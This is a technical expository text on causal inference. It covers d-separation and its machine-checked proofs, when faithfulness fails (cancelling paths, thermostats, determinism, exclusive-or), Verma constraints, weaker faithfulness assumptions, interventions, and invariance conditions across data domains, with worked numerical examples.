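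Meek calls the consequence strong completeness. The older result, atomic completeness, did not rule out that a graph on discrete variables could imply "F ⊥ B | C or A ⊥ E" without implying either part. Strong completeness rules this out because a single distribution violates both parts. D-separation therefore finds everything that the arrows imply about independence, including "and" and "or" combinations, and no other rule could find more without using the probabilities. Boeken and colleagues show that faithful distributions also exist for continuous variables and for mixtures of continuous and discrete ones.

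However, the existence of a faithful distribution is no evidence that the population being studied has one. The same polynomial argument also underlies separate claims that unfaithful distributions are rare.

### A machine-checked account without probabilities

In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (June 2026) interpreted d-separation in terms of how changes spread through a system. They verified the central theorem in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof.

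To find out whether variables u and v in a structural causal model are separated given a set Z, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose noise terms that give the variables in Z their required values.
2. Change the value of u by altering the noise terms of u itself or of ancestors that reach u without passing through Z.
3. If an altered noise term belongs to a member of Z, or to an ancestor that reaches it without passing through another member, one may repair that member. A repair alters noise terms from the same group, and it may make further repairs necessary.
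4. Stop when every variable in Z has its original value again and u still has its new one.

Variables u and v are "semantically separated" given Z if v always ends at its starting value, whatever the functions, the starting values and the repairs. Zhang and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when Z d-separates u from v. They assume only that each variable has at least two possible values and that one can tell whether two values are equal.

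Suppose that the collider w in the graph u → w ← v records whether u and v differ, and that we hold w at "differ". If u changes from 0 to 1 while v is 1, w switches to "same". One way to repair this is to change v to 0, which is why u and v are not separated given w.

In the graph u → z₁ → z₂ ← v, with both z₁ and z₂ known, changing u disturbs z₁ and, through it, z₂. The altered noise term reaches z₂ only through z₁, so step 3 lets us repair z₁ but not change v. Repairing z₁ also restores z₂, and v keeps its value.

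The qualifier "whatever the functions" makes soundness and completeness asymmetric here too. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical experiment on caffeine and students' grades. In the graph being tested, caffeine has no effect on grades once courseload is fixed. The experimenters raise a student's caffeine intake and, if this changes the student's courseload, restore the courseload to its original level. If the grades still change, the graph is wrong, but it may also be wrong if they never change, because the actual functions may happen not to pass the change in caffeine on to grades. Zhang and colleagues' completeness result covers all functions that fit the graph, whereas an experiment involves only the actual ones.

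Sargsyan (2026), in *A cubical formalisation of conditional independence, Bayesian conditioning, and Pearl's d-separation soundness*, checked the probabilistic side with another proof assistant, Cubical Agda. The proof covers soundness for every finite graph when the conditioning variables are set by intervention, and it relies on a factorisation over ancestors like the one above. For ordinary conditioning on observed values, it covers only the basic chain, fork and collider patterns. Sargsyan leaves completeness to future work.

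### Which inference needs which assumption

The table applies the distinction to common inferences.

| Inference | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The graph d-separates X from Y given Z, so they are independent given Z. | Markov condition |
| The graph d-separates X from Y given Z, but they are dependent given Z, so the graph is wrong. | Markov condition |
| Two variables are dependent given every set of other variables, so an arrow joins them. | Markov condition, with no hidden common causes or selection |
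| The graph d-connects X and Y given Z, so they are dependent given Z. | Faithfulness |
| The graph d-connects X and Y given Z, but they are independent given Z, so the graph is wrong. | Faithfulness |
| Two variables are independent given some set, so no arrow joins them. | Faithfulness |
| Arrows join A to C and B to C, and A and B are independent, so C is a collider between them. | Faithfulness |
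| The graph d-connects a model's representation φ(X) and the domain, so φ(X) violates an invariance condition. | Faithfulness |
| The graph's d-separations are exactly the independencies in the data. | Both |

Inferring that an arrow is present thus requires different assumptions from inferring that it is absent. If no arrow joins two variables and the graph is complete, some set d-separates them, and the Markov condition makes them independent given that set. Dependence that remains whichever set we condition on is therefore evidence of an arrow, even without assuming faithfulness. Independence is evidence against an arrow only if we can rule out that the arrow exists but produces no detectable dependence.

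In the second row, "the graph is wrong" may simply mean that it omits a hidden common cause or a selection effect.

We usually don't need full faithfulness to reach a single conclusion. To conclude that F and C are dependent in the six-variable graph, we only need to know that F changes the probabilities of C on average over A. A subject expert may be able to defend this claim because it concerns only one mechanism. Faithfulness would add 182 other dependencies about which the expert may have no opinion. If we have measured F and C, we can test for the dependence in the data instead of assuming it. Algorithms that learn a whole graph from data can't avoid the assumption in these ways, because they interpret many independencies without an expert to justify each one.

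### Distributions without a perfect map

For some distributions, no directed graph satisfies the perfect-map assumption. Suppose four people, North, East, South and West, sit around a square table, and each answers yes or no to a question. Neighbours tend to agree, because the probability of any combination of answers is proportional to 2 raised to the number of neighbouring pairs with the same answer.

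North and South are not neighbours, but their answers are related because both tend to agree with East and West. If North answers yes, South answers yes with probability 61%. Given that East answered yes, South answers yes with probability 71% if North answers yes and 62% if North answers no. Given that East and West both answered yes, South answers yes with probability 80% whatever North answers. So North ⊥ South | {East, West}, and by symmetry East ⊥ West | {North, South}. These are the only independencies between two people.

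Suppose a directed graph without cycles were a perfect map. Neighbours are dependent whatever else we know, so arrows must join the four neighbouring pairs. No arrow can join North to South or East to West, since an arrow would d-connect them given any set. The graph is therefore a ring of four arrows. They cannot all point the same way round, because that would be a cycle, so at least one of the four people has two arrows pointing at them. Say this is East. Then East is a collider on the path North → East ← South, so conditioning on East and West d-connects North and South. But North and South are independent given East and West, so the graph is not a perfect map.

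We can still draw a useful I-map. We take the people in the order North, East, West, South and give each one as parents the smallest set of predecessors that makes the other predecessors irrelevant. The arrows are then North → East, North → West, East → West, East → South and West → South. This graph correctly implies that North and South are independent given the other two, but because of the arrow between East and West, it doesn't imply that East and West are independent given North and South. Every independence we read from the graph holds, but a dependence we read from it may not. An undirected graph with four lines around the table would represent both independencies.

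Selection can produce this distribution. Suppose the four people answer by tossing separate fair coins. Each neighbouring pair then takes a check, which it always passes if the two answers match and passes with probability ½ if they differ. If a study records only the rounds in which all four pairs pass, its data have the probabilities above. A causal graph that includes the four checks and conditions on them gives the right independencies. The difficulty arises only when the directed graph is limited to the four answers.

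Deciding whether a perfect map exists is hard in general, and Verma and Pearl warned that the test may be intractable, although a minimal I-map is practical to construct. *Causal models have no complete axiomatic characterization* (2008) shows that no complete set of axioms picks out the lists of independencies that some directed graph captures exactly. But there are partial tests. *Stable Independence in Perfect Maps* (2012) derives properties shared by every list that has a directed perfect map, so a list that lacks one of them has no such map. *Faithfulness of Probability Distributions and Graphs* (2017) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a broader class that includes undirected graphs. One condition is that if two variables are independent both with and without conditioning on a third, the third must be independent of at least one of the two.

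Another response is to use a different kind of diagram. *Factored space models* (2024) represents variables as functions of independent background factors. Every distribution that has a directed graph as a perfect map also has a perfect map of this kind, and so do some distributions for which no directed graph is a perfect map.

### Constraints that are not independencies

When all variables are measured, the conditional independencies are all that a graph implies about the distribution. Hidden variables can add a different kind of equation, called a Verma constraint. *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017) traces these constraints to work by Robins in 1986 and by Verma and Pearl in 1990.

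Suppose a hospital uses two versions of a blood test. The test version (A) affects the result (B), doctors choose the treatment (C) based only on the result, and the treatment affects recovery (D). The patient's underlying health (U), which nobody records, affects both the result and recovery. The graph is A → B → C → D, with B ← U → D.

No arrow joins A and D, because the version of the test affects recovery only through the treatment. But no set of measured variables d-separates them. If we condition on neither B nor C, the path A → B → C → D is open. If we condition on B, or on its descendant C, we open the path A → B ← U → D. The only independence among the measured variables is A ⊥ C | B.

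The missing arrow still has a testable consequence. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026) gives the formula: the sum over B of

P(D | A, B, C) × P(B | A)

does not depend on A. To see why, write P(D | A, B, C) as an average of P(D | C, U) over the values of U, weighted by P(U | A, B). C drops out of the weights because doctors see only the test result. Multiplying by P(B | A) and summing over B turns the weights into P(U | A), which equals P(U) because the version of the test has nothing to do with the patient's health. What is left is the average of P(D | C, U) over the whole population, and A has disappeared.

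Suppose half of the patients are healthy, and treated patients recover with probability 80% if healthy and 40% if not. The old test gives a good result to 20% of patients regardless of their health. The new test gives a good result to 80% of healthy patients and 20% of the others. Treated patients then recover at the following rates.

| Test version | Recovery after a good result | Recovery after a bad result | Share with a good result | Weighted average |
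|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| New | 72% | 48% | 50% | 60% |

Among treated patients with the same result, recovery depends on the version of the test, because a good result on the new test is a sign of good health. But when we weight each recovery rate by how common the result is, the average is 60% for both versions. If real data gave clearly different averages, the graph would be wrong, perhaps because the new test itself helps or harms patients.

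One can read the constraint as an independence in a modified experiment. If a lottery assigned the treatment, the arrow from B to C would disappear. B would then be a collider without descendants, and d-separation would give A ⊥ D | C. The weighted average reconstructs that experiment from ordinary data. Nested Markov models extend this idea to all hidden-variable graphs, and for discrete variables their constraints are the only equations such a graph implies. Deriving these constraints requires the factorisation with the hidden variables included, but not faithfulness.

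These constraints can distinguish graphs that have the same d-separations. Adding an arrow A → D to the hospital graph leaves A ⊥ C | B as the only independence but removes the Verma constraint. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (2013, first published in 2002) points out that an algorithm that learns graphs from conditional independencies alone cannot tell such models apart. A graph may therefore be a perfect map of the independencies among the measured variables and still imply a Verma constraint that the data violate.

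This extra work is unnecessary for hidden-variable graphs in which ordinary independencies imply all the equality constraints. *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (2020) identifies a class of such graphs and gives an algorithm that determines whether a graph implies any equality constraints. Where Verma constraints do occur, using them to make estimates more precise is still difficult. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (2026) notes that there is no general theory for doing this, partly because the constraints are hard to express as ordinary restrictions on conditional means.

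## When the data contain independencies the graph does not show

Two variables can be independent in the data even though the graph d-connects them. This happens trivially when an arrow has no effect, as with the six separate coin tosses. It can also happen when every arrow has an effect. Two effects may cancel, a regulator may suppress a disturbance, one variable may fix the value of another, or a cause may matter only in combination with a second cause.

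### Cancelling paths

Suppose A affects C both directly and through B:

B = 0.5 × A + U_B
C = 0.8 × B − 0.4 × A + U_C

A and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Raising A by one unit raises B by 0.5, which raises C by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but the direct arrow lowers C by 0.4. A and C are therefore uncorrelated and, because the variables are jointly normal, independent. Given B, only the direct effect connects them, and their correlation is −0.34.

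The only independence in these data is A ⊥ C, which is also the only one the graph A → B ← C implies. The graph is therefore a perfect map of the data, but it is the wrong causal graph. It omits the arrow from A to C and reverses the one from B to C, so it predicts that intervening on B would not change C. More observations of the same three variables would not reveal the error.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) illustrates this case with an example Hesslow published in 1976. Birth control pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause thrombosis. If the two effects are equally large, taking the pill is unrelated to the risk of thrombosis.

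Some cancellations leave evidence in the data. Suppose a longer indirect path, A → B → D → C, cancels a direct arrow A → C. The independencies are then A ⊥ C, A ⊥ D | B and B ⊥ C | {A, D}. A perfect map would have to connect the variables in a row, A – B – D – C. B cannot be a collider, because A and D are independent given B, and D cannot be one, because B and C are independent given a set that contains D. But a row without colliders d-connects A and C, which are independent. No graph therefore has exactly these independencies, so faithfulness must have failed.

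An additional variable can also help. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) adds a fourth variable to a cancelling triangle, as another cause of the intermediate variable. PC and GES, two standard graph-learning algorithms, made about three errors on the resulting graph, which has only four arrows. TAM, an algorithm that relies on a condition other than faithfulness, recovered the graph perfectly.

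### Regulation

Boeken and colleagues give a thermostat as a realistic example. Someone opens a window (A), the thermostat turns up the heating (B), and the warmth exactly offsets the cold air, so the room temperature (C) does not change. The graph is the same triangle as before, but here the thermostat is designed to produce the cancellation.

Kennaway (2015) argues in *When causation does not imply correlation* that control systems violate faithfulness whatever their parameters. Suppose each kilowatt of heating raises a room g degrees above the outdoor temperature, and a controller adjusts the heating to keep the room at 20 °C. If g = 5 and the outdoor temperature falls from 10 °C to 0 °C, the heating rises from 2 to 4 kilowatts. If g = 10, it rises from 1 to 2. Either way, the room stays at 20 °C, apart from small fluctuations.

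The outdoor temperature directly affects the room temperature but is almost uncorrelated with it. It is almost perfectly correlated with the heating, which it affects only through the room temperature. Changing g does not alter this pattern, whereas changing any one coefficient in the earlier example would destroy the cancellation.

Living things contain similar mechanisms. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes a gene that affects a second gene both directly and through a third, which compensates for changes in the first. Suppressing the first gene therefore leaves the second gene's activity unchanged.

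### Deterministic relations

Suppose the outdoor temperature D affects ice-cream sales A and electricity use C, and a perfectly accurate thermometer gives the reading B. The graph has arrows from D to A, B and C. Conditioning on B leaves the path A ← D → C open, so A and C are d-connected given B. But B always equals D, so A and C are independent given B.

B and D always have the same value, so D and A are also independent given B, although D causes A. We cannot tell from the data which of B and D affects sales, so this independence only appears to be evidence against the arrow D → A.

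Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to such cases with a rule they called D-separation, with a capital D, which also treats a variable as known if its parents' known values determine it. For example, suppose a bank computes a loan's interest rate from the applicant's credit score alone, and the rate affects both default and early repayment. Given the score, the path default ← rate → early repayment is open under ordinary d-separation but blocked under D-separation, because the score determines the rate.

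The rule would not help with the thermometer, because it works only from parents to children and D is the parent of B. Boeken and colleagues accordingly say that D-separation accounts for part of the determinism.

Near-copies cause similar problems to exact copies and are harder to spot. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives the example of climate data on a grid, where neighbouring points have nearly the same values. Faithfulness may fail among the individual points but hold among whole regions, which is a reason to treat each region as a single variable with many components.

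### Exclusive-or

Let A and B be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let C = A xor B, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. C is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the value of A, because B is equally likely to differ from A or match it. C is therefore independent of A and, by the same reasoning, of B. All three pairs are independent, but each pair becomes dependent given the third variable, because any two of the variables determine the other.

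C remains independent of each coin even if noise gives it the wrong value 10% of the time. But if there is no noise and B shows 1 with probability 0.6, then C is 1 with probability 0.6 when A = 0 and 0.4 when A = 1, so a test of A and C can detect the dependence. B and C remain independent as long as A is fair.

Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026) extend the example to three coins in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*. If C records whether the number of ones is odd, even knowing two of the coins gives no information about C. Similar interactions can occur with continuous variables, and Marx and colleagues mention a foreign-exchange data set with strong three-way interactions.

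A chain can also contain an independence that the graph does not show. Suppose A determines the colour of a product, C records both its colour and its weight, and the shipping cost B depends only on the weight. The graph is A → C → B and both arrows have an effect, but A and B are independent. This requires C to have at least three values. If C has only two, then by the equation for the relay, A and B can be independent only if A never varies or one of the arrows has no effect.

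### The argument that failures are rare

Many of these failures depend on exact numerical values. In the cancelling triangle, the direct effect must equal minus the product of the other two effects. Boeken and colleagues plot the combinations of coefficients that satisfy this equation, which form a curved surface in three-dimensional space.

Meek's polynomial argument for strong completeness shows that unfaithful parameters have measure zero, or zero volume, in every discrete model. Spirtes and colleagues had proved the same for linear models with normally distributed variables. So if we draw the parameters at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of getting an unfaithful model is zero.

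The argument requires a model with finitely many parameters, because the set of all possible distributions has no standard notion of volume. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Boeken and colleagues therefore use a different notion of rarity. They prove that, among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given graph, the faithful ones are open and dense:

- **Open:** a faithful distribution stays faithful under any sufficiently small change that preserves the Markov condition.
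- **Dense:** there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one.

They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

The proof handles one dependence at a time. Let P be a distribution in which A and B are independent although the graph d-connects them, and let Q be a distribution for the same graph in which they are dependent. We mix a small share of each mechanism of Q into the corresponding mechanism of P. For any fixed values of the other variables involved, the amount by which independence fails is a polynomial in this share. The polynomial isn't zero everywhere, so it has finitely many roots, and a small enough share produces a dependence. The graph has finitely many d-connections, and the intersection of finitely many open and dense sets is also open and dense.

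We have to mix the mechanisms separately, because mixing the two joint distributions would amount to tossing one coin to choose between P and Q for all variables at once. That coin would act as a hidden common cause and could violate the Markov condition.

Boeken and colleagues prove similar results for several restricted classes of models, provided the class contains at least one faithful model. For regular exponential families, which cover many standard distributions, they show that the unfaithful parameters have measure zero. The results extend to graphs with hidden variables if we require faithfulness only among the measured variables.

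However, an open and dense set can be small. For example, if we list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 and put an open interval of length 0.005 around the first, one half as long around the second, and so on, the intervals contain every rational number. Their union is therefore open and dense between 0 and 1, but its total length is at most 0.01. So the theorem about unrestricted distributions does not show that unfaithful ones are improbable.

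The result also depends on how we measure closeness between distributions. Boeken and colleagues note that under weak convergence, which compares only averages of continuous functions, every distribution has others arbitrarily close to it in which A and B are independent given a continuous C. Lee and colleagues reasonably call such choices somewhat arbitrary.

### Whether real systems resemble random ones

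Neither argument concerns how real systems come to have their parameters. Andersen (2013), in *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why it Matters*, argues that we should expect faithfulness to fail in systems that evolved to keep some quantity in balance. Selection can favour the very parameter values that the measure-zero argument excludes. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright makes a similar point in *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007) about designed systems, whose builders often deliberately offset harmful side effects. Kennaway goes further and concludes that no method that requires faithfulness applies to control systems.

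In *Homogeneity, Selection, and the Faithfulness Condition*, Steel (2006) replies that selection makes exact failures likely only in a homogeneous population, and that the populations researchers study are usually not homogeneous. Variation between individuals can undo an independence. Suppose the direct effect in the triangle is −0.3 for half of the population and −0.5 for the other half. A and C are still uncorrelated, but C varies more when A is far from zero, so the two are dependent.

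Weinberger (2018), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, treats the parameters as effects of further variables. If nothing coordinates two parameters, an exact cancellation between them would be a coincidence. Researchers can therefore look for something that adjusts one path to offset another, such as natural selection or a thermostat.

In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), Zhang and Spirtes show that data can reveal some failures of the faithfulness assumption, so an algorithm can assume only part of it and check the rest.

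The critics are right that random parameters are a poor model of a regulated system. Exact independence may be unusual even in such a system, since an ordinary thermostat reacts only after the room has begun to cool. But the remaining dependence can be far too weak to detect in a realistic sample, and then it affects the analysis in the same way as exact independence would.

### How common near-violations are

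Meek remarked that the interesting questions about learning from data concern near-violations. If the direct effect in the triangle is −0.38 instead of −0.4, faithfulness holds, but the correlation between A and C is only 0.016. A test at the 5% level needs about 32,000 observations to detect this correlation four times out of five, but about 75 to detect the dependence between A and C given B.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, measured how much of the parameter space lies close to a violation of faithfulness. They used a stricter condition that Zhang and Spirtes had introduced, λ-strong faithfulness. It requires the partial correlation between two variables to exceed λ in absolute value for every conditioning set that leaves them d-connected. The set of models that fail this condition has positive volume because it includes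 a layer around each surface of exact violations.

In their simulations, they generated random graphs with 3, 5 and 10 variables, 10,000 for each combination of size and density. They drew the coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, gave all noise terms variance 1, and found the smallest non-zero partial correlation in each model. With 10 variables and an average of two neighbours per variable, this correlation was below 0.001 in about 70% of models, below 0.01 in about 90%, and below 0.1 in nearly all. Detecting a correlation of 0.01 as reliably as in the example above takes about 78,000 observations, and detecting one of 0.001 takes almost eight million.

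Uhler and colleagues also proved lower bounds for particular kinds of graph. For ten variables and λ = 0.01, their formulas give the following.

| Graph | Minimum share of parameter space that fails | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with all arrows pointing away from one variable | 1 − (1 − λ)⁹ | 8.6% |
| Single ring, ignoring arrow directions | 1 − (1 − λ)⁴⁶ | 37% |
| One cause, eight intermediate variables, one common effect | 1 − (1 − λ)¹⁰³² | over 99.99% |

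In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so effects cannot cancel, and a correlation is weak only if some coefficient is small. Excluding small coefficients therefore helped greatly in simulations with trees. It made hardly any difference for the graph in the bottom row, where many paths join the same variables and even large effects can nearly cancel.

These percentages can mislead because a model fails if even one d-connected pair has a weak dependence given one conditioning set. Ten variables form 45 pairs with 256 possible conditioning sets each, or 11,520 combinations. A researcher who needs only one dependence among the d-connected combinations faces a much smaller risk. The percentages also depend on the choice of a uniform distribution for the coefficients. Uhler and colleagues note that more coefficients near zero would increase the share of failures and more near −1 and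 1 would reduce it.

Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Since Faithfulness Fails*, used partial rank correlations to make similar measurements for nonlinear models built from randomly initialised neural networks with added noise. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the models were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1.

They then tested how near-violations affect learning. For 90 data sets on five variables, they scored every possible graph, training separate networks for every possible set of parents, which left limited data as the main source of error. They counted a graph as recovered if the learned graph had the same d-separations. They recovered 26 of the graphs with 250 observations, 34 with 2,500, and only 35 with 8,000. The data sets that required 8,000 observations all had an estimated λ below 0.05.

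Four published neural methods also made more errors on data with a lower λ, with a rank correlation of −0.46 across 90 ten-variable models. Olko and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new approach. Their results support that conclusion for synthetic, purely observational data but do not show how often real systems come close to a violation. The estimate of λ is also rough for nonlinear data, because a partial rank correlation can miss a dependence and can be nonzero for d-separated variables.

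Small samples can hide even sizeable dependencies. In an example by Lee and colleagues, C is 1 with probability 90% if exactly one of three coins shows 1, and 10% otherwise. C also depends on each coin by itself, being 1 with probability 50% if the coin shows 0 and 30% if it shows 1. The Grow and Shrink algorithm looks for the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes a target independent of all others. With 100 observations, it found 28% of the boundary's members, while a version that conditions on up to two further variables when looking for each dependence found all of them. With 1,000 observations, both versions found every member.

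### Weaker assumptions

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that allow some failures of faithfulness but still narrow down the possible graphs. The table shows four of them applied to the cancelling triangle and to exclusive-or.

| Assumption | What it requires of the causal graph | Cancelling triangle | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency faithfulness | Variables joined by an arrow are dependent given every set of other variables | fails | fails |
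| Frugality | No graph that satisfies the Markov condition has fewer arrows | fails | holds |
| Pearl's minimality | No graph that satisfies the Markov condition implies the same independencies and more | fails | holds |
| SGS-minimality | Removing arrows would always break the Markov condition | holds | holds |

SGS stands for Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) describes the idea behind Pearl's version as leaving only a minimal set of independencies without a causal explanation.

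For the triangle, this idea leads to the wrong answer. The false graph A → B ← C has two arrows instead of three and implies A ⊥ C, which the true graph does not, so frugality and Pearl's minimality both favour the false one. SGS-minimality leaves five of the 25 possible graphs on three variables, including the true one. For exclusive-or it leaves three, one with each variable as the collider.

A method that makes stronger assumptions about the equations can rely on a weaker assumption about independence. Marx and colleagues note that SGS-minimality is sufficient for methods that assume additive noise, where each variable is a function of its parents plus an independent noise term.

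Orientation faithfulness, the companion to adjacency faithfulness, applies when two variables share a neighbour but no arrow joins them. If the neighbour is a collider between them, the two variables must be dependent given every set that contains it. Otherwise, they must be dependent given every set that omits it. Zhang and Spirtes showed that if adjacency faithfulness holds, one can detect every failure of orientation faithfulness from the data. In the shipping example, A and B are independent both with and without conditioning on C, so the data satisfy neither condition.

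Marx and colleagues propose an assumption for exclusive-or called 2-adjacency faithfulness. Two variables joined by an arrow may appear independent in every pairwise test, provided that including a third variable reveals the dependence whatever else we condition on. They prove that three variables related in this way always include a collider, and that we can use another cause to identify it. Suppose a variable W affects whether C responds to the coins. We can tell that C is the collider because W is dependent on C but independent of each coin, and becomes dependent on A once we know both B and C.

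The three-coin example violates this assumption too, so Lee and colleagues allow a dependence to appear only after conditioning on up to k other variables. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026), in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, instead define a minimal dependence set. The target is independent of each member alone but depends on it given the others, and no smaller set has this property. In the exclusive-or example, A and B form such a set for C. Their algorithm, MD-PC, looks for these sets and returns the candidate graphs that remain possible under their assumptions.

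These methods have to examine more combinations of variables than ordinary pairwise tests do. Frugality can require even more computation, because a direct search considers every causal order, and ten variables have more than 3.6 million orders.

### Identifying arrows by intervention

Mazaheri and colleagues use interventions to recover arrows that cancellation hides. Their method requires complete ("hard") interventions, as when a biologist knocks out a gene. It has two steps:

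1. Intervene on each variable separately, record which other variables change, and draw arrows to them. Then add an arrow wherever a sequence of arrows leads from one variable to another.
2. For each arrow, fix the other candidate parents of its target by intervention and change the variable at its tail. Delete the arrow if the target does not respond.

In the cancelling triangle, intervening on A changes B but not C, and intervening on B changes C. In step 1, we therefore draw A → B and B → C, then add A → C because the first two arrows form a sequence. In step 2, we fix B and raise A by one unit. C falls by 0.4, so A → C stays.

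The method requires only that an intervention changes a child if no other directed path leads to that child, including when we fix other variables. If we measure change by shifts in the mean, a linear model nearly violates this condition only when a coefficient is close to zero. With ten arrows and uniform coefficients, just under 10% of models have at least one coefficient within 0.01 of zero. Uhler and colleagues' comparable figure for partial correlations was about 90%, although the two thresholds apply to different quantities.

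Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows. It made about four errors when interventions shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise and could target any number of variables at once. With shifts of one standard deviation, it had no clear advantage over methods that use conditional independence. Those conditional-independence methods made about 15 to 19 errors when the simulated models contained cancelling paths. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it could request additional interventions on several variables at once, while the other methods received a fixed set of data.

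The method assumes no hidden common causes, and it may need to fix nearly all variables at once. It also fails for exclusive-or with fair coins. Setting A to 1 leaves C equally likely to be 0 or 1, so step 1 misses the arrow from A to C.

### What a practitioner can do

When a conclusion does require faithfulness, knowing the causal order removes much of the difficulty. If A comes before B and B before C, the data cannot have come from A → B ← C. We can then estimate the coefficients on the arrows into C by regressing C on A and B, which gives −0.4 and 0.8. Uhler and colleagues point out that near-cancellation would not be a problem in their three-variable example if we knew the order, because we could test for each arrow using only its own coefficient.

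Other remedies depend on the suspected failure. For exclusive-or, an analyst can test whether C depends on A and B jointly. If two measurements always agree, the data can't separate their effects, so the analyst can drop one or combine them. In a regulated system, the analyst can switch off the regulator, for example by holding the heating constant before opening the window. If that is impossible, the lack of correlation between the window and the room temperature is only weak evidence that the window has no effect.

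Simulations can show how much accuracy a given method loses when the data contain independencies that the graph does not show. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit for time-series methods that brings two paths closer to full cancellation step by step, or shrinks effects towards zero, so that an analyst can see how quickly a method's errors increase.

It also helps to report the range of dependencies the data allow, as well as the test result. With 1,000 observations, an estimated correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.06 to 0.06. A test at the 5% level would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.05 about two times out of three.

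## Deriving invariance conditions across domains

A model trained on X-rays from some hospitals may fail at another because the scanners or the patients differ. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital or a camera. A prediction of Y carries over to a new domain if it uses variables S for which P(Y | S) is the same in every domain. An invariance condition is a statement that some distribution is the same in every domain. We can find such conditions with d-separation once the graph includes the domain as a variable.

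### Invariance as conditional independence

Suppose we pool the data from all domains and add a column D that records where each row came from. P(Y | S) is the same in every domain if

P(Y | S, D = d) = P(Y | S), for every domain d.

Y ⊥ D | S means that the distribution of Y given S is the same in every domain D. We can compare these distributions only at values of S that occur in more than one domain. If one hospital treats only children, its data can't show whether adults with a given symptom are as likely to have a disease there as at other hospitals.

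In *Causality-inspired ML*, Magliacane uses the example graph X₁ → Y → X₂ ← D. In every domain, X₁ averages 10 and Y is 3 × X₁ plus noise. X₂ is −2 × Y plus noise in one domain and 10 × Y plus noise in another. The collider X₂ blocks the only path between Y and D, so Y ⊥ D | X₁, and a regression of Y on X₁ works in every domain.

Conditioning on X₂ opens the path. A regression of Y on X₂ alone has a slope of about −0.49 in the first domain and 0.10 in the second. Y averages 30 in both domains, but the regression fitted in the first predicts about −146 for a typical case in the second.

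### Drawing the domain node

Researchers usually choose which hospitals to include, so some frameworks treat D as a decision. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) treats it as a random variable and sets the probability of each domain to its share of the pooled data. Collecting twice as many rows from one hospital changes P(D) but not P(Y | S, D), so it doesn't affect which invariance conditions hold.

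The invariance conditions depend on the direction of the arrow between D and the other variables. Suppose a disease Y causes a visible sign V, and D is the hospital. If the hospitals' scanners show the sign differently, the graph is Y → V ← D. Y and D are d-separated, so P(Y) is the same at every hospital, but conditioning on V connects them. If doctors instead send patients with the sign to a specialist hospital, the graph is Y → V → D. Y and D are now d-connected, but conditioning on V separates them, so P(Y | V) is the same at every hospital.

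Many analyses assume that no variable in the system affects D. This is easy to defend if the domains are age groups, or if an experimenter fixed the conditions before measuring anything. It fails if the domains are treatments a doctor chose after examining the patient.

A further assumption is that D shares no unmeasured cause with the other variables. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* illustrates it with an experiment in which a coin toss decides which plants receive sugar dissolved in water and which receive nothing. If the data record only who got sugar, a difference in growth looks like an effect of sugar, although the water may be responsible. Drawing sugar ↔ growth as well as sugar → growth avoids this conclusion.

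As long as nothing affects D, the edges D → V and D ↔ V imply the same invariance conditions, because both have an arrowhead at V and D is an endpoint of every path we check.

We also have to decide whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. A disease causes the signs on an X-ray, whereas a person labelling photographs picks each label by looking at the features. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital and 50% at another have a disease, and that at both hospitals the sign appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The graph is D → Y → V, where D is the hospital, Y the disease and V the sign, and P(V | Y) is invariant. P(Y | V) is not, because the probability that a patient with the sign has the disease is 31% at the first hospital and 80% at the second. If Y were instead a label that somebody assigned by looking at V, the graph would be D → V → Y and P(Y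 | V) would be invariant.

### Selection diagrams

A single node D can show that a mechanism differs somewhere, but not between which domains. Selection diagrams add this information. *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) defines them with a node S for each pair of domains and an arrow from S to every variable whose function or noise distribution may differ between the two. If a set Z d-separates A from S, P(A | Z) is the same in both domains.

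Let hospital 1 be the one where 10% of patients have the disease. Hospital 2 has a prevalence of 50%, but now its scanner shows the sign in 60% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A new hospital has hospital 2's patient population and hospital 1's scanner. For hospital 1 and the new hospital, S points at Y, so P(V | Y) is the same in both. For hospital 2 and the new hospital, S points at V, so P(Y) is the same in both. A patient with the sign at the new hospital therefore has the disease with probability

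(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

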